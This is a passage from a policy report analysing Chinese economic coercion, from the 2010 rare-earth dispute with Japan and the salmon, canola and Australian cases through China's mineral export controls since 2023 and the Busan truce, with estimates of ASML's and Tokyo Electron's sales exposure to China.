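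Wang and colleagues add that the customs categories mix cheap light rare earths with much more valuable heavy ones, so a shortage of heavy rare earths might not show up in the totals. They give more weight to what people said at the time. Japan's economy ministry surveyed 152 firms that autumn, and 66 replied. All 31 that traded in rare earths reported trouble importing them, and 45 percent reported cargo stopped in the customs area, according to Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*. Vekasi notes that Japanese firms had a motive to exaggerate. But China's commerce minister suggested on television that Chinese exporters might be holding back shipments out of patriotism, and he would have had little reason to say so if shipments were normal. Chinese officials probably obstructed exports unevenly for some weeks, but the trade data are good enough to rule out a near-total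 cutoff lasting three months.

The obstruction did limited economic damage. Gholz and Hughes (2019), quoted by Evenett and Fritz, found that Japanese firms got by with recycling, substitutes, inventories and some smuggled material. Rare-earth prices rose more than tenfold, but they peaked in the summer of 2011, long after the dispute with Japan. China had also cut its export quota for all countries in July 2010, by 72 percent for the rest of that year. Attributing the whole price rise to the dispute would therefore greatly overstate R.

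Vekasi tried to separate the dispute's effect from those of quotas and prices with a statistical model of monthly imports from 2005 to 2014. The dispute itself pushed Japan to diversify its suppliers more than the United States did, although CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* rejects claims that Japan has freed itself from Chinese supply. Alfaro and colleagues find in *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* that China's 2010 restrictions also prompted innovation in industries abroad that use rare earths, possibly enough to leave those industries better off.

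China got the captain back within days. The rare earth restrictions may not have been the reason, since Beijing had also detained four Japanese nationals, cancelled ministerial meetings and discouraged tourism. China gained nothing in the larger dispute over the islands. Japan kept control of them and in 2012 bought several from their private owner, which set off a worse dispute.

### Norwegian salmon

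In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. The committee is independent of the Norwegian government, but China froze relations with Oslo anyway and imposed new border inspections on Norwegian salmon, causing delays that can ruin fresh fish. Norway had sold China 10,793 tonnes of salmon by October 2010, but the next year's figure was 5,756 tonnes, according to IntraFish, a trade publication. The value fell by 56 percent.

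Kolstad's *Too big to fault* estimates the loss with the synthetic control method, which combines other countries into an artificial Norway whose exports to China tracked the real country's before the prize. It treats the gap that opened afterwards as the effect of the sanctions. By this estimate, Norway lost $125 million to $176 million in direct fish exports to China between 2011 and 2013, and $780 million to $1.3 billion in direct exports of all kinds. By 2014 its exports had returned to normal.

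These are small sums for Norway. Statistics Norway's *Export and import from China* puts the country's total exports in 2010 at about 800 billion kroner, or roughly $130 billion. Even the upper estimate of the loss is about 0.3 percent of that per year. The true loss was probably lower, because much of the salmon reached China anyway. In 2016, Chen and Garcia documented extensive smuggling and rerouting, much of it through Vietnam and Hong Kong. *Effects of Insulting a Nation*, a master's thesis at BI Norwegian Business School, estimates that other countries re-exported up to $560 million of Norwegian salmon. If even half of that salmon went to China, its value would exceed Kolstad's estimate of the direct loss of fish exports.

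Yet Norway made political concessions. Kolstad finds that it voted with China more often on United Nations human rights resolutions immediately after the prize. Voting records are weak evidence on their own, because agreement also depends on which resolutions come up. A clearer sign came in May 2014, when Norwegian ministers declined to meet the Dalai Lama. In December 2016 the two governments restored relations with a joint statement. In it, Norway declared that it "fully respects China's sovereignty" and promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests (quoted in The Diplomat, *Norway-China Relations 'Unfrozen'*, 2016).

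By then Norway's exports had been back to normal for about two years, so the measured losses cannot fully explain the statement. Norway also wanted to resume the free-trade talks that China had suspended, and its companies were missing out on a growing market. A before-and-after study of existing trade does not include deals that firms never had the chance to make.

### Australian barley, wine and coal

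In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Relations were already poor, partly because Australia had excluded China's Huawei from its 5G networks. From May, China disrupted imports of at least nine Australian products. It imposed duties of about 80 percent on barley and later up to 218 percent on wine. Chinese ports and power companies also stopped accepting Australian coal, though the government issued no public order.

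Australia looked very exposed because China bought more than half of its exported barley, cotton, lobsters and logs. By November 2020 sales of the restricted products to China had dropped almost to nothing, but Australia's worldwide exports of them began to rise that month. Most of the industries made up much of the loss elsewhere, judging by the six months after each restriction compared with the same months a year earlier. Barley went to Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Mexico, and coal to India, Japan and South Korea. When Chinese smelters bought more Chilean copper ore, Australian mines took over some of Chile's customers in Japan.

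Wine fared much worse, because an exporter has to build demand for a brand before foreign shops will stock it. Logs were also hard to sell elsewhere, since China accounted for about half of world imports. Some producers instead chipped their timber and sold China the wood chips, which it had not restricted. Lobster exporters had sent 96 percent of their catch to China. Their official sales there stopped, while their exports to the rest of the world rose more than tenfold. Most of this lobster went to Hong Kong, and smugglers took it to the mainland by truck and speedboat.

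The comparison makes the outcome look somewhat better than it was, because Australia had a record barley harvest that season and commodity prices were rising. Exporters would have earned even more without the restrictions, and some lost a premium that only Chinese customers paid. Still, Australia's total goods exports to China fell by just 2 percent in 2020, largely because China kept buying iron ore, which it could not easily get elsewhere.

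The Australian government kept the policies that China objected to, and in 2021 it moved closer to the United States through the AUKUS submarine agreement. China removed the barley duties in August 2023 and the wine duties in March 2024, after a new Australian government had softened its tone and suspended complaints at the World Trade Organization. This is good evidence that an ally can outlast an import restriction, at least if it sells bulk goods with many possible buyers. Japan could not redirect its exports so easily, because many of them are specialised machines and components designed for particular customers.

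### Korean shops and Lithuanian components

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system whose radar, China argued, could monitor areas deep inside Chinese territory. Much of China's response affected services and consumer brands. China told travel agencies to stop selling group tours, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. Chinese inspectors closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, a Korean retailer that had provided land for the system, on fire-safety grounds. Lotte sold its stores in China the following year. Lim and Ferguson, two political scientists who studied the dispute, call such measures informal sanctions. Beijing did not have to announce them and could deny them.

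Korean goods exports to China nonetheless rose by about 14 percent in 2017, because Chinese factories needed Korean memory chips and Beijing did not restrict them. Total trade figures therefore do not show the dispute's effect. The Bank of Korea estimated that the dispute reduced economic growth by 0.4 percentage points that year, a larger national loss than Norway's and probably larger than Australia's.

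Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, compares Chinese imports before and after several political conflicts between 2008 and 2019, including ones with South Korea, Japan and the United States. Imports fell more sharply when the conflict set off large protests and consumer boycotts. With only a few conflicts to compare, the difference could instead reflect how serious each one was. But Yue finds the same pattern within the 2012 island dispute, when imports from Japan fell more in parts of China where nationalism was stronger. If Yue is right, Lotte and other consumer brands are more vulnerable than a chipmaking equipment supplier that sells to a few large factories.

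In October 2017 China and South Korea agreed to repair relations. South Korea's foreign minister had just told parliament that Seoul was not considering additional THAAD batteries, would not join an American regional missile-defence network and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into an alliance. The existing battery stayed. Seoul said these were already its positions, and President Moon, who took office that May, had been sceptical of the deployment before his election. Chinese pressure may therefore have produced only a public promise to do what Moon preferred, though that promise concerned future military cooperation with Washington. China did not fully lift its ban on group tours until August 2023.

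Lithuania had much less trade to lose, because China had been buying only about 1 percent of its exports. In November 2021 it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", a name that Beijing regards as a step towards recognising a separate state. Within weeks Lithuanian exporters could no longer select their country in China's customs system. Chinese customs recorded about 90 percent less in imports from Lithuania that December than a year earlier. Lithuania's total exports still grew in 2022.

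China therefore pressed multinational companies, including German manufacturers, to remove Lithuanian components from goods they sold in China. This put a much larger share of Lithuania's economy at risk, since it sells a lot to German supply chains. Lithuania's president publicly called the choice of name a mistake, but the government kept both the office and the name. The EU challenged China at the World Trade Organization in January 2022, suspended the case two years later and then let it lapse. Such pressure would be harder to trace in a larger economy, because Chinese customs records don't show when a German company quietly changes suppliers.

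### Canadian canola

In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. In March 2019 China revoked the licences of two large Canadian exporters of canola, an oilseed, saying their shipments contained pests. Chinese importers grew wary of other Canadian suppliers too. China had been buying about 40 percent of Canada's canola exports. An estimate for the Canola Council of Canada, an industry group, put the cost at between C$1.5 billion and C$2.4 billion by August 2020, counting lower prices as well as lost sales. Industry groups have a reason to estimate high, but lower prices do affect every canola farmer, including those who never sold to China.

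Canada did not release Meng. She went home in September 2021 after reaching an agreement with American prosecutors, and China released two Canadians it had detained days after her arrest. Their detention makes it hard to judge the effect of the canola restrictions alone. Canada put off a decision on Huawei's 5G equipment for years while other American allies made theirs, and the delay may have been a concession to either the detentions or the canola restrictions. China restored the two exporters' licences in May 2022, and Canada banned Huawei from its 5G networks the next day.

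The second canola dispute began in August 2024, when Canada announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, matching an American one, and a 25 percent tariff on Chinese steel and aluminium. In March 2025 China imposed retaliatory duties of 100 percent on canola oil, canola meal and peas, and 25 percent on pork and seafood. That August it added a provisional duty of 75.8 percent on canola seed. Canada had sold China almost C$5 billion of canola products in 2024, most of it seed. China's ambassador said openly that Beijing would drop the canola duties if Canada dropped the car tariff.

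In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a deal in Beijing under which Canada would admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a tariff of 6.1 percent. In return, Canada expected China to cut the total duty on canola seed to about 15 percent by March and to lift the extra duties on canola meal, peas and some seafood until at least the end of the year.

Although this dispute concerned tariffs rather than chip controls, it is the closest test of whether agricultural pressure can weaken an ally's alignment with Washington. Canada copied an American measure against China, and China penalised Canadian farmers and stated its terms for lifting the penalties. Ten months later, Canada partly withdrew the measure in exchange for relief. None of the other five cases involved such an explicit exchange.

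Canola sales to China were worth well under 1 percent of Canada's economy, so national losses alone would not explain the deal. But about 40,000 farms grow the crop, mostly in three western provinces. A loss of C$1 billion would average C$25,000 per canola farm, but only about C$25 per person if spread across all Canadians. Farmers therefore have a strong reason to organise and lobby, while most other people would hardly notice the loss. Saskatchewan's premier, Scott Moe, pressed for a settlement and travelled to Beijing with Carney. The car industry is also concentrated, and Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, attacked the deal on its behalf. Whether farm pressure succeeds therefore depends partly on whom the concession would hurt.

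Several other things made this concession easier. Washington had imposed tariffs on Canadian steel and cars in 2025, so Canada had less reason to expect a reward for following American policy. Canadian drivers would get cheaper cars. The quota was small, at less than 3 percent of the Canadian market, and the 100 percent tariff still applied to imports above it. Even so, about a week after the announcement, President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China.

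In the participation condition, S, the security Canada gained from the car tariff, was low, and doubt about Washington had reduced it further. A government that believes chip controls slow China's military would give up more by relaxing them. It also has less freedom to do so, because Washington could still apply the foreign direct product rule. The Canadian deal is fairly strong evidence that farm losses can lead an ally to relax a policy it values mainly for trade or for good relations with Washington, but much weaker evidence about a control the ally values for its own security.

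### Counting cases, and the threats that leave no record

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) recorded 152 cases of Chinese coercive diplomacy between 2010 and 2020, 100 against governments and 52 against companies. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, counted 123 cases of economic coercion between February 2010 and March 2022. The totals differ partly because ASPI included detentions and travel warnings as well as economic measures.

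The databases help show how widely China applies pressure and which methods it prefers, but they are a poor guide to how much harm it does, because a boycott of one clothing brand and a restriction on a country's main crop can each count as one case. Researchers also have to decide whether an informal measure was political. Including every suspicious food-safety notice would count some ordinary trade disputes as coercion, but waiting for Beijing to admit a motive would miss most of the cases.

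A more serious problem is that these sources mostly record threats that failed at first. Suppose China threatens ten governments over a planned policy. Six quietly drop it. The other four go ahead, China restricts their trade, and one later gives in. Trade data would show four restrictions and one success, a rate of 25 percent, although the threats worked on seven of the ten governments. The four that resisted also probably expected to cope best, so their measured losses would understate what the other six had feared.

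China's choice of products biases the estimates in the same direction. It kept buying Australian iron ore and Korean memory chips because it needed them. The goods it restricted were mostly ones it could replace, and goods with many sellers often have many buyers too. Estimates from past cases therefore reflect retaliation that did little economic harm to China. Beijing might accept greater harm in a dispute over chipmaking equipment, because the equipment matters more to it than the award of a Nobel Prize did.

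Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. Beijing may mainly threaten targets it expects to yield, in which case a high success rate would not apply to a government with stronger reasons to resist.

Restrictions can also influence countries that China has not targeted. Australia's government did not back down in 2020, but a minister in another country who watched Australian winemakers lose their largest export market might have decided against calling for any inquiry. Studies of Australian exports could not detect that effect. It would take evidence from before a policy is announced, such as draft rules that officials later narrowed, diplomatic records, or private lobbying like Toyota's warning to Tokyo in 2024.

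## Notices and shipment data on China's mineral controls since 2023

China's mineral controls since 2023 are more directly relevant to chips than the salmon or canola restrictions were, because most of them came within days of a new American or Dutch measure. They are also better documented, since China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) publishes each control as a dated notice and the customs administration publishes monthly export figures. Outsiders can therefore check when Beijing acted and how far trade fell, but its motives are harder to determine because the same dates and tonnages often fit several explanations.

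### The sequence of notices

*Beijing's critical raw material weapon* (Teer, 2026), a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies, pairs most of these notices with the Western measures that preceded them.

| Western measure | Chinese notice | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rule on DUV machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 3 |
| Wider US chip controls, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 |
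| No obvious trigger | Licences for antimony, 15 August 2024 | – |
| US controls on high-bandwidth memory, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, 3 December 2024 | 1 |
| 10 percent US tariff, 1 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium, 4 February 2025 | 3 |
| "Reciprocal" US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | 2 |
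| US rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, 29 September 2025 | Rules on foreign goods with traces of Chinese rare earths, 9 October 2025 | 10 |

Six of the seven notices followed a Western measure by ten days or less, which is too regular to be a coincidence. But the table leaves out Western measures that were not followed by a mineral notice. In September 2024, for example, the Netherlands extended its licensing to more DUV machines, and China did not restrict another mineral in the following weeks. The only allied measure in the table is the Dutch rule of 2023. The dates are therefore good evidence that China was responding to the United States, but not evidence that every ally that tightens a control will face a mineral notice within days.

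It is also unclear from the dates when Beijing began to prepare. In October 2024, six months before the rare-earth notice, it started requiring miners, refiners and exporters to record their sales in a national traceability system. The October 2025 rules were long and technical, so officials probably spent more than ten days drafting them. Beijing may have been preparing penalties for the next American measure, or it may have wanted the controls anyway and used American measures as an opportunity to introduce them. Teer thinks the controls serve industrial policy as well as retaliation, because they make foreign manufacturers more dependent on China.

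The first controls applied to exports to every country. The December 2024 ban was the first to single out the United States. Under its re-export clause, anyone in any country who passed the banned Chinese materials on to an American buyer became liable under Chinese law. For example, a German trader who resold Chinese germanium to an American lens maker would violate the ban.

The April 2025 notice did the most damage. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) required export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, their alloys and compounds, and magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium. Terbium and dysprosium keep magnets working at high temperatures, as in car motors. The requirement took effect the day it was announced. Customs officers who doubt an exporter's declaration hold the goods while they ask questions, so even shipments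 that need no licence can be delayed. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation and did not mention tariffs, chips or the United States.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) tried to extend its authority beyond China's borders. Under its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. The ministry would in principle refuse applications for exports to foreign military users, blacklisted companies, and subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. It would review applications for exports used to make advanced chips case by case. The notice's reach resembled that of the American foreign direct product rule.

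The notice also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. Teer reads it as allowing Beijing to block a Japanese magnet made entirely from Australian ore refined in Malaysia if one supplier had used one Chinese machine. Ministry officials would not confirm to European companies that the rules covered only components, not finished products, so a Volkswagen shipped from Germany to the United States might have needed a Chinese licence for its magnets. China suspended the rules for foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December 2025, so no company has yet had to comply with them.

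### How the ministry grants and withholds licences

Under a licence requirement, Chinese companies can still export the controlled items if the commerce ministry approves. The exporter's application identifies the foreign buyer, the final user and the purpose. For items that may affect national security, officials also need permission from the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission. The ministry is supposed to decide within 45 days. In a survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China that Teer cites, 40 percent of companies said it took longer, and 42 percent reported further delays at customs.

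Chinese officials can put pressure on one country without issuing a notice about it. They can delay German applications while approving Korean ones, or approve one carmaker's order and ignore its competitor's. If the German government complains, they can blame a backlog. By early September 2025, five months after the rare-earth notice, the ministry had approved 19 of the 141 applications that European companies reported to the chamber, or 13 percent. A small office flooded with new paperwork could have produced that figure, but so could deliberate delay. Teer reports that the ministry has refused every European application for military use, which is harder to explain as a backlog.

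A general licence lets an exporter ship repeatedly to a named customer, usually for a year, without applying each time. According to Teer's sources, Chinese officials had suggested that such licences would cover about 80 percent of European industry, but by spring 2026 only dozens of European companies benefited from one. The licences also limit a customer's purchases in any year to its annual average over the previous three, and in any three months to a quarter of that average. A company that bought 8, 10 and 12 tonnes of magnets in 2023, 2024 and 2025 could buy at most 10 tonnes in 2026 and 2.5 tonnes in any three months. It could keep its existing factory running but would struggle to build a reserve or expand.

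Applications also give Beijing information. Exporters and their customers have had to supply production data, pictures of factories, the names of buyers and, in some cases, photographs of sensitive parts such as drone motors. The EU flags urgent cases to the Chinese authorities to try to speed them up, but this may reveal which companies could least withstand a delay. In a dispute over chipmaking equipment, officials could use these records to target a company that has influence over its government and little of the mineral in stock.

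### How far magnet shipments fell and recovered

China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell sharply after the April 2025 notice and recovered by July. Bloomberg's *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025) gives the figures for exports to the United States in May and July. Worldwide exports for May and June can be calculated from the growth rates in *China rare earth magnet exports jump 158% after trade truce* and Metals Mine's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to the U.S. Snap Back*.

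| 2025 | To all countries (tonnes) | To the United States (tonnes) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | about 1,240 | 46 | 4% |
| June | about 3,190 | about 350 | 11% |
| July | 5,577 | 619 | 11% |

July's total was 5.7 percent higher than a year earlier, so it is a reasonable guide to normal trade. Total exports in May were more than three-quarters below July's level, and exports to the United States were more than 90 percent below. The notice named no country, yet the American share of China's magnet exports in May was about a third of its June and July level. Evenett and Fritz used a similar comparison to look for the alleged 2010 embargo on Japan and found nothing unusual. The difference here is much clearer, although some American buyers may have postponed orders because US tariffs on Chinese goods were at their height until mid-May.

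Allies suffered badly, even if Washington was the main target. Teer suggests that Beijing had to restrict almost everyone because American firms could otherwise have bought Chinese materials through third countries, and because American arms makers already depend on Japanese and European components made with those materials. Beijing would have issued the same worldwide notice if it mainly wanted to frighten allies, so the notice's scope is not evidence of which aim mattered more.

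Magnet shipments to the United States did not keep up with the recovery. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that worldwide exports set a record in the first half of 2026, although China had begun restricting sales to Japan that January. Over roughly the same period, shipments to the United States were 20 percent below their 2022–24 average, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026). Slow licensing can explain this gap, but so might the 25 percent tariff on Chinese permanent magnets that Washington had scheduled for January 2026. Weak world demand cannot, because worldwide exports were at a record.

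Longer comparisons also need care. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths* puts the fall in magnet shipments to the United States at 22 percent in the year to April 2026. That period includes the collapse of May and June 2025, which accounts for roughly half of the annual fall if normal trade is about 600 tonnes a month.

In August 2026 shipments to the United States dropped again, to 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier. Capital Economics, a consultancy, thought that China was testing the truce by approving licences more slowly. But MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) also reports declines of 17 percent for Japan and 22 percent for Germany. Shipments to Germany, which is not a party to the truce, fell most, so the August figures are weak evidence that China was putting pressure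 on Washington in particular. Weak demand may also have contributed. Analysts in Mining Weekly's *China's July rare earth exports hit a four-month low amid demand lull* (2026) attributed July's drop in total rare-earth exports to a quiet summer after buyers had stocked up in spring.

### Other materials, and what customs totals leave out

Companies that make magnets outside China have had more trouble getting supplies than companies that buy finished ones. Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group, found that China shipped 29 tonnes of the controlled rare-earth metals and compounds to the United States in July 2026, all of it yttrium oxide. Before the controls, monthly shipments often exceeded 50 tonnes and sometimes 100. In Bloomberg's *US Rare Earth Buyers Still See China Curbs Despite Trump Deal* (2025), buyers and officials had already said that finished magnets were arriving but the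 ingredients for making magnets in the United States were not.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the United States imported only traces of dysprosium and terbium before 2025 and had few factories that could use them. Even so, China would have good reason to release magnets and withhold their ingredients if it wanted to protect its own magnet industry, but little reason if it wanted only to punish Washington. The pattern fits industrial policy better than retaliation, and an ally could not expect to end it just by relaxing a chip control.

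Chinese exports of materials other than rare earths also fell. Teer tracks exports of fifteen materials and products, including gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, in customs data up to December 2025. Exports of twelve were still below their levels before the controls, ten of them by more than a third. The data may be unreliable, however. An expert told Teer that Chinese figures for gallium and germanium sent to Europe in 2025 had "irreconcilable differences" from the EU's import figures.

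Totals for all rare earths are even weaker evidence of retaliation. Export tonnage fell by 8.7 percent in the first ten months of 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) reports that export value in October was 45 percent higher than a year earlier. The different periods, higher prices or a shift towards more expensive metals could explain the gap. Much of the tonnage is light rare earths that need no licence, so a shortage of heavy ones may not show in the total, as may have happened in 2010.

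The magnet figures have a similar limitation. The customs code includes ordinary magnets that the April notice does not cover, so the total can be high even while China keeps refusing exports of the heat-resistant kinds. The code also leaves out magnets inside other products. If a carmaker stops importing magnets and buys complete motors from China instead, it will appear to have lost its supply when it has moved some of its manufacturing to China. American carmakers warned the White House in 2025 that they might have to do this.

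Prices help distinguish scarce supply from weak demand. In 2025, dysprosium and terbium cost four times as much in Europe as in China. Traders free to export would have bought in China and sold in Europe until the gap narrowed, and weak demand would have pushed European prices down. Licensing requirements were evidently still keeping material from buyers who wanted it, even after magnet exports had returned to normal.

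### Whether the April 2025 cut was about ASML

The claim about these controls that matters most to this report's main question is that China used them to stop a chip control before an ally adopted it. In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Teer (2026) says that China made the April 2025 cut in response to both President Trump's tariffs and his administration's push for much tighter limits on ASML's exports to China.

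The timing suggests that China issued the notice in response to the tariffs Trump had announced two days earlier. Teer (2025) gave the same explanation that May, writing that Beijing had introduced the controls in response to the "Liberation Day" tariffs. His May 2026 study also links the notice only to the tariffs. It mentions a threat of unprecedented American technology restrictions, but dates that threat to May and June 2025, after the notice.

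Pressure on ASML may still have affected how the ministry used its new power. Officials decided on applications for months after April and could have approved fewer because Washington was threatening new restrictions. Teer cites a June 2025 report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that China was using raw materials as a bargaining weapon against the EU, and says Beijing has sought access to ASML's more advanced machines. If Chinese negotiators raised ASML while European factories were running short of magnets, Dutch officials would have understood the connection without an explicit threat.

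Teer also credits the cut with preventing a vast expansion of controls on ASML. This is much harder to establish, because Washington wanted a trade deal too and the Dutch already had commercial and legal objections before the shortage. Strong evidence would be records of Chinese officials offering licences in return for Dutch restraint, or Dutch papers showing that ministers dropped a planned control because of the magnet shortage. Without such evidence, the ASML explanation is plausible for the slow approvals of mid-2025 but weak for the April notice.

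### The Busan truce

By October 2025, the United States and China had each just issued a rule that alarmed the other. The American Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Until then, a listed company could often buy American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule also covered subsidiaries in allied countries, including the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Removing it was a key Chinese aim in the talks, according to *US-CHINA*, a briefing from the financial news service MNI.

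Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Over the next two weeks China suspended all six of its October notices, which covered rare earths, batteries and superhard materials, and then its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also suspended other countermeasures, including restrictions on certain American companies. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and halved the 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. Both governments suspended port fees on each other's ships.

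| Suspended measure | Original end of suspension | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| China's October 2025 notices | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

China kept the controls that had caused the 2025 shortage. *China suspends export controls on certain critical minerals*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, notes that Beijing made no further announcement about the April 2025 licensing rules. The older licensing rules for gallium, germanium and graphite also stayed, so suspending the ban on sales to the United States returned American buyers to ordinary licensing, under which officials could still delay shipments. The ban on dual-use exports to the American military remained in force. Washington kept its main controls on chips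 and equipment.

The White House said that under the deal China would issue general licences amounting to the "de facto removal" of every control since 2023, but Beijing never announced that publicly. Teer writes that Chinese officials reluctantly told the EU the next day that the terms would apply to Europe too, but the ministry then approved far fewer general licences than European industry had expected. An ally that relied on the American account would have thought its supply much safer than it was.

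The truce did not prevent new retaliation. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and dozens of other Chinese companies to a list of firms that it says support China's military. On 22 June, China barred exports of dual-use items to ten American companies and barred its government agencies from buying from 46. The commerce ministry said it was responding to "malicious actions" by Washington (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*). The motive is unusually clear here because the ministry named the American measure it was answering.

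Most of these measures do little harm to their targets. Arms makers such as Lockheed Martin were not selling weapons to the Chinese government, and analysts quoted in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) pointed out that Beijing had spared Nvidia. But the ten companies included MP Materials, which runs the only active American rare-earth mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet factory. The American government owns part of both. Chen Bo, one of the analysts, thought that the companies relied little on China but that Beijing was showing it knew where the new supply chain was vulnerable. That choice of targets fits Clayton and colleagues' model of a dominant supplier.

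The restriction directly affected allied companies because it applies to Chinese-origin goods wherever the seller is. A Japanese or German firm that supplied MP Materials with Chinese-made equipment on the dual-use list would violate it. The firm could face Chinese penalties for helping to build the mineral supply that allied governments want.

In November 2026, both governments extended the truce by two months instead of another year. They were still negotiating a lasting trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The Chinese extensions end on different days, 10 and 27 January, but this probably has no strategic meaning, because the original suspensions had also ended 17 days apart. The short term matters more, because a company deciding whether to order Chinese magnets for a new factory would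 not know which rules would apply when the factory opened.

### What allies could learn from the exchange

At Busan, Washington gave up an export control partly to secure minerals, and it had made a similar trade that summer. In May 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chip-design software to China, including sales by Germany's Siemens, and in July it lifted the restriction as part of a deal that restored magnet supplies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the magnet deal to the decision to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Teer sees American policy shifting from preserving the largest possible technological lead to bargaining over access.

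These exchanges gave an ally reason to raise its estimate of p, the chance that China would retaliate against it. Supply denial had worked against the United States, so Beijing could expect it to work against a smaller economy. The exchanges also lowered S, the security an ally gains from joining a control, because Washington might soon trade the control away, a doubt that Chinese pressure had helped create. An ally could do everything Washington asked, lose sales and anger Beijing, and then see American officials give up the policy in return for magnets.

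However, the United States lost fairly little by giving up the Affiliates Rule, which had been in force for only six weeks and closed a loophole without restricting any new chip or machine. China had issued the October notices ten days after the rule, so in much of the Busan exchange each side withdrew its latest measure. A Dutch official could reasonably conclude that Washington would bargain over additions to the controls but keep their core. The H20 decision fits this interpretation less well, because that chip's sale depended on the core US limits on computing power.

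The truce did not stop Washington from adding controls either. On 19 November 2026, ten days after extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, it began requiring licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies through advanced American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers. China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures, but on 24 November Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) announced that Beijing would leave its gallium and germanium ban suspended for another two months.

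## Estimates of what retaliation and lost sales would cost

An ally that tightens its controls on chipmaking equipment loses Chinese orders and risks losing Chinese minerals. In the participation condition, these costs are L and pR. L is fairly easy to estimate for a given year because companies report their sales to China. R, the harm from retaliation, is much less certain. Estimates for Japan alone range from 0.1 to 3.2 percent of national output.

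### What ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to China

ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. New machines brought in €24.5 billion, and servicing and upgrades €8.2 billion. The market research firm TrendForce reports that Chinese customers bought 33 percent of the machines by value. That is about €8.1 billion, or 25 percent of total sales. If they also bought 33 percent of the servicing and upgrades, China's share of total sales would be 33 percent. The midpoint between 25 and 33 percent is 29 percent, or about €9.4 billion.

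ASML expects about 20 percent of its sales to come from China in 2026. It forecasts total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, so China would contribute €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion, roughly €2 billion less than in 2025. An estimate of the cost of a new Dutch control that used 2025 sales as its baseline would wrongly include this drop. The forecast for China could also be too low. In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide around 25 percent of that year's revenue, but the actual share was higher, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). IO+ says the MATCH Act puts $9 billion of sales at risk, which is close to everything ASML expects to sell in China in 2026.

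Lost revenue overstates lost income. ASML's gross margin is 53 percent, so losing €7.3 billion of sales would cost it about €3.9 billion in gross profit if it found no other buyers. Much of the remaining revenue would have gone to suppliers, including Zeiss and Trumpf in Germany. Other buyers may be hard to find. ASML's growth in 2026 comes mainly from EUV machines, which China cannot buy, and the company says demand for its mainstream machines outside China was weak in 2025.

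A ban on servicing would cut ASML's income from machines it has already sold, because servicing brings in money for as long as a machine runs. If China accounts for at most 33 percent of ASML's servicing revenue, the loss would be no more than €2.7 billion a year. But a servicing ban would affect Chinese factories sooner than a ban on new machines, because the machines they already depend on would become less reliable.

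Tokyo Electron depends on China even more. It sold about ¥2.4 trillion of equipment and services in the year to March 2025, of which roughly ¥1 trillion, or about two-fifths, came from China.

### How allied equipment sales grew after the American controls

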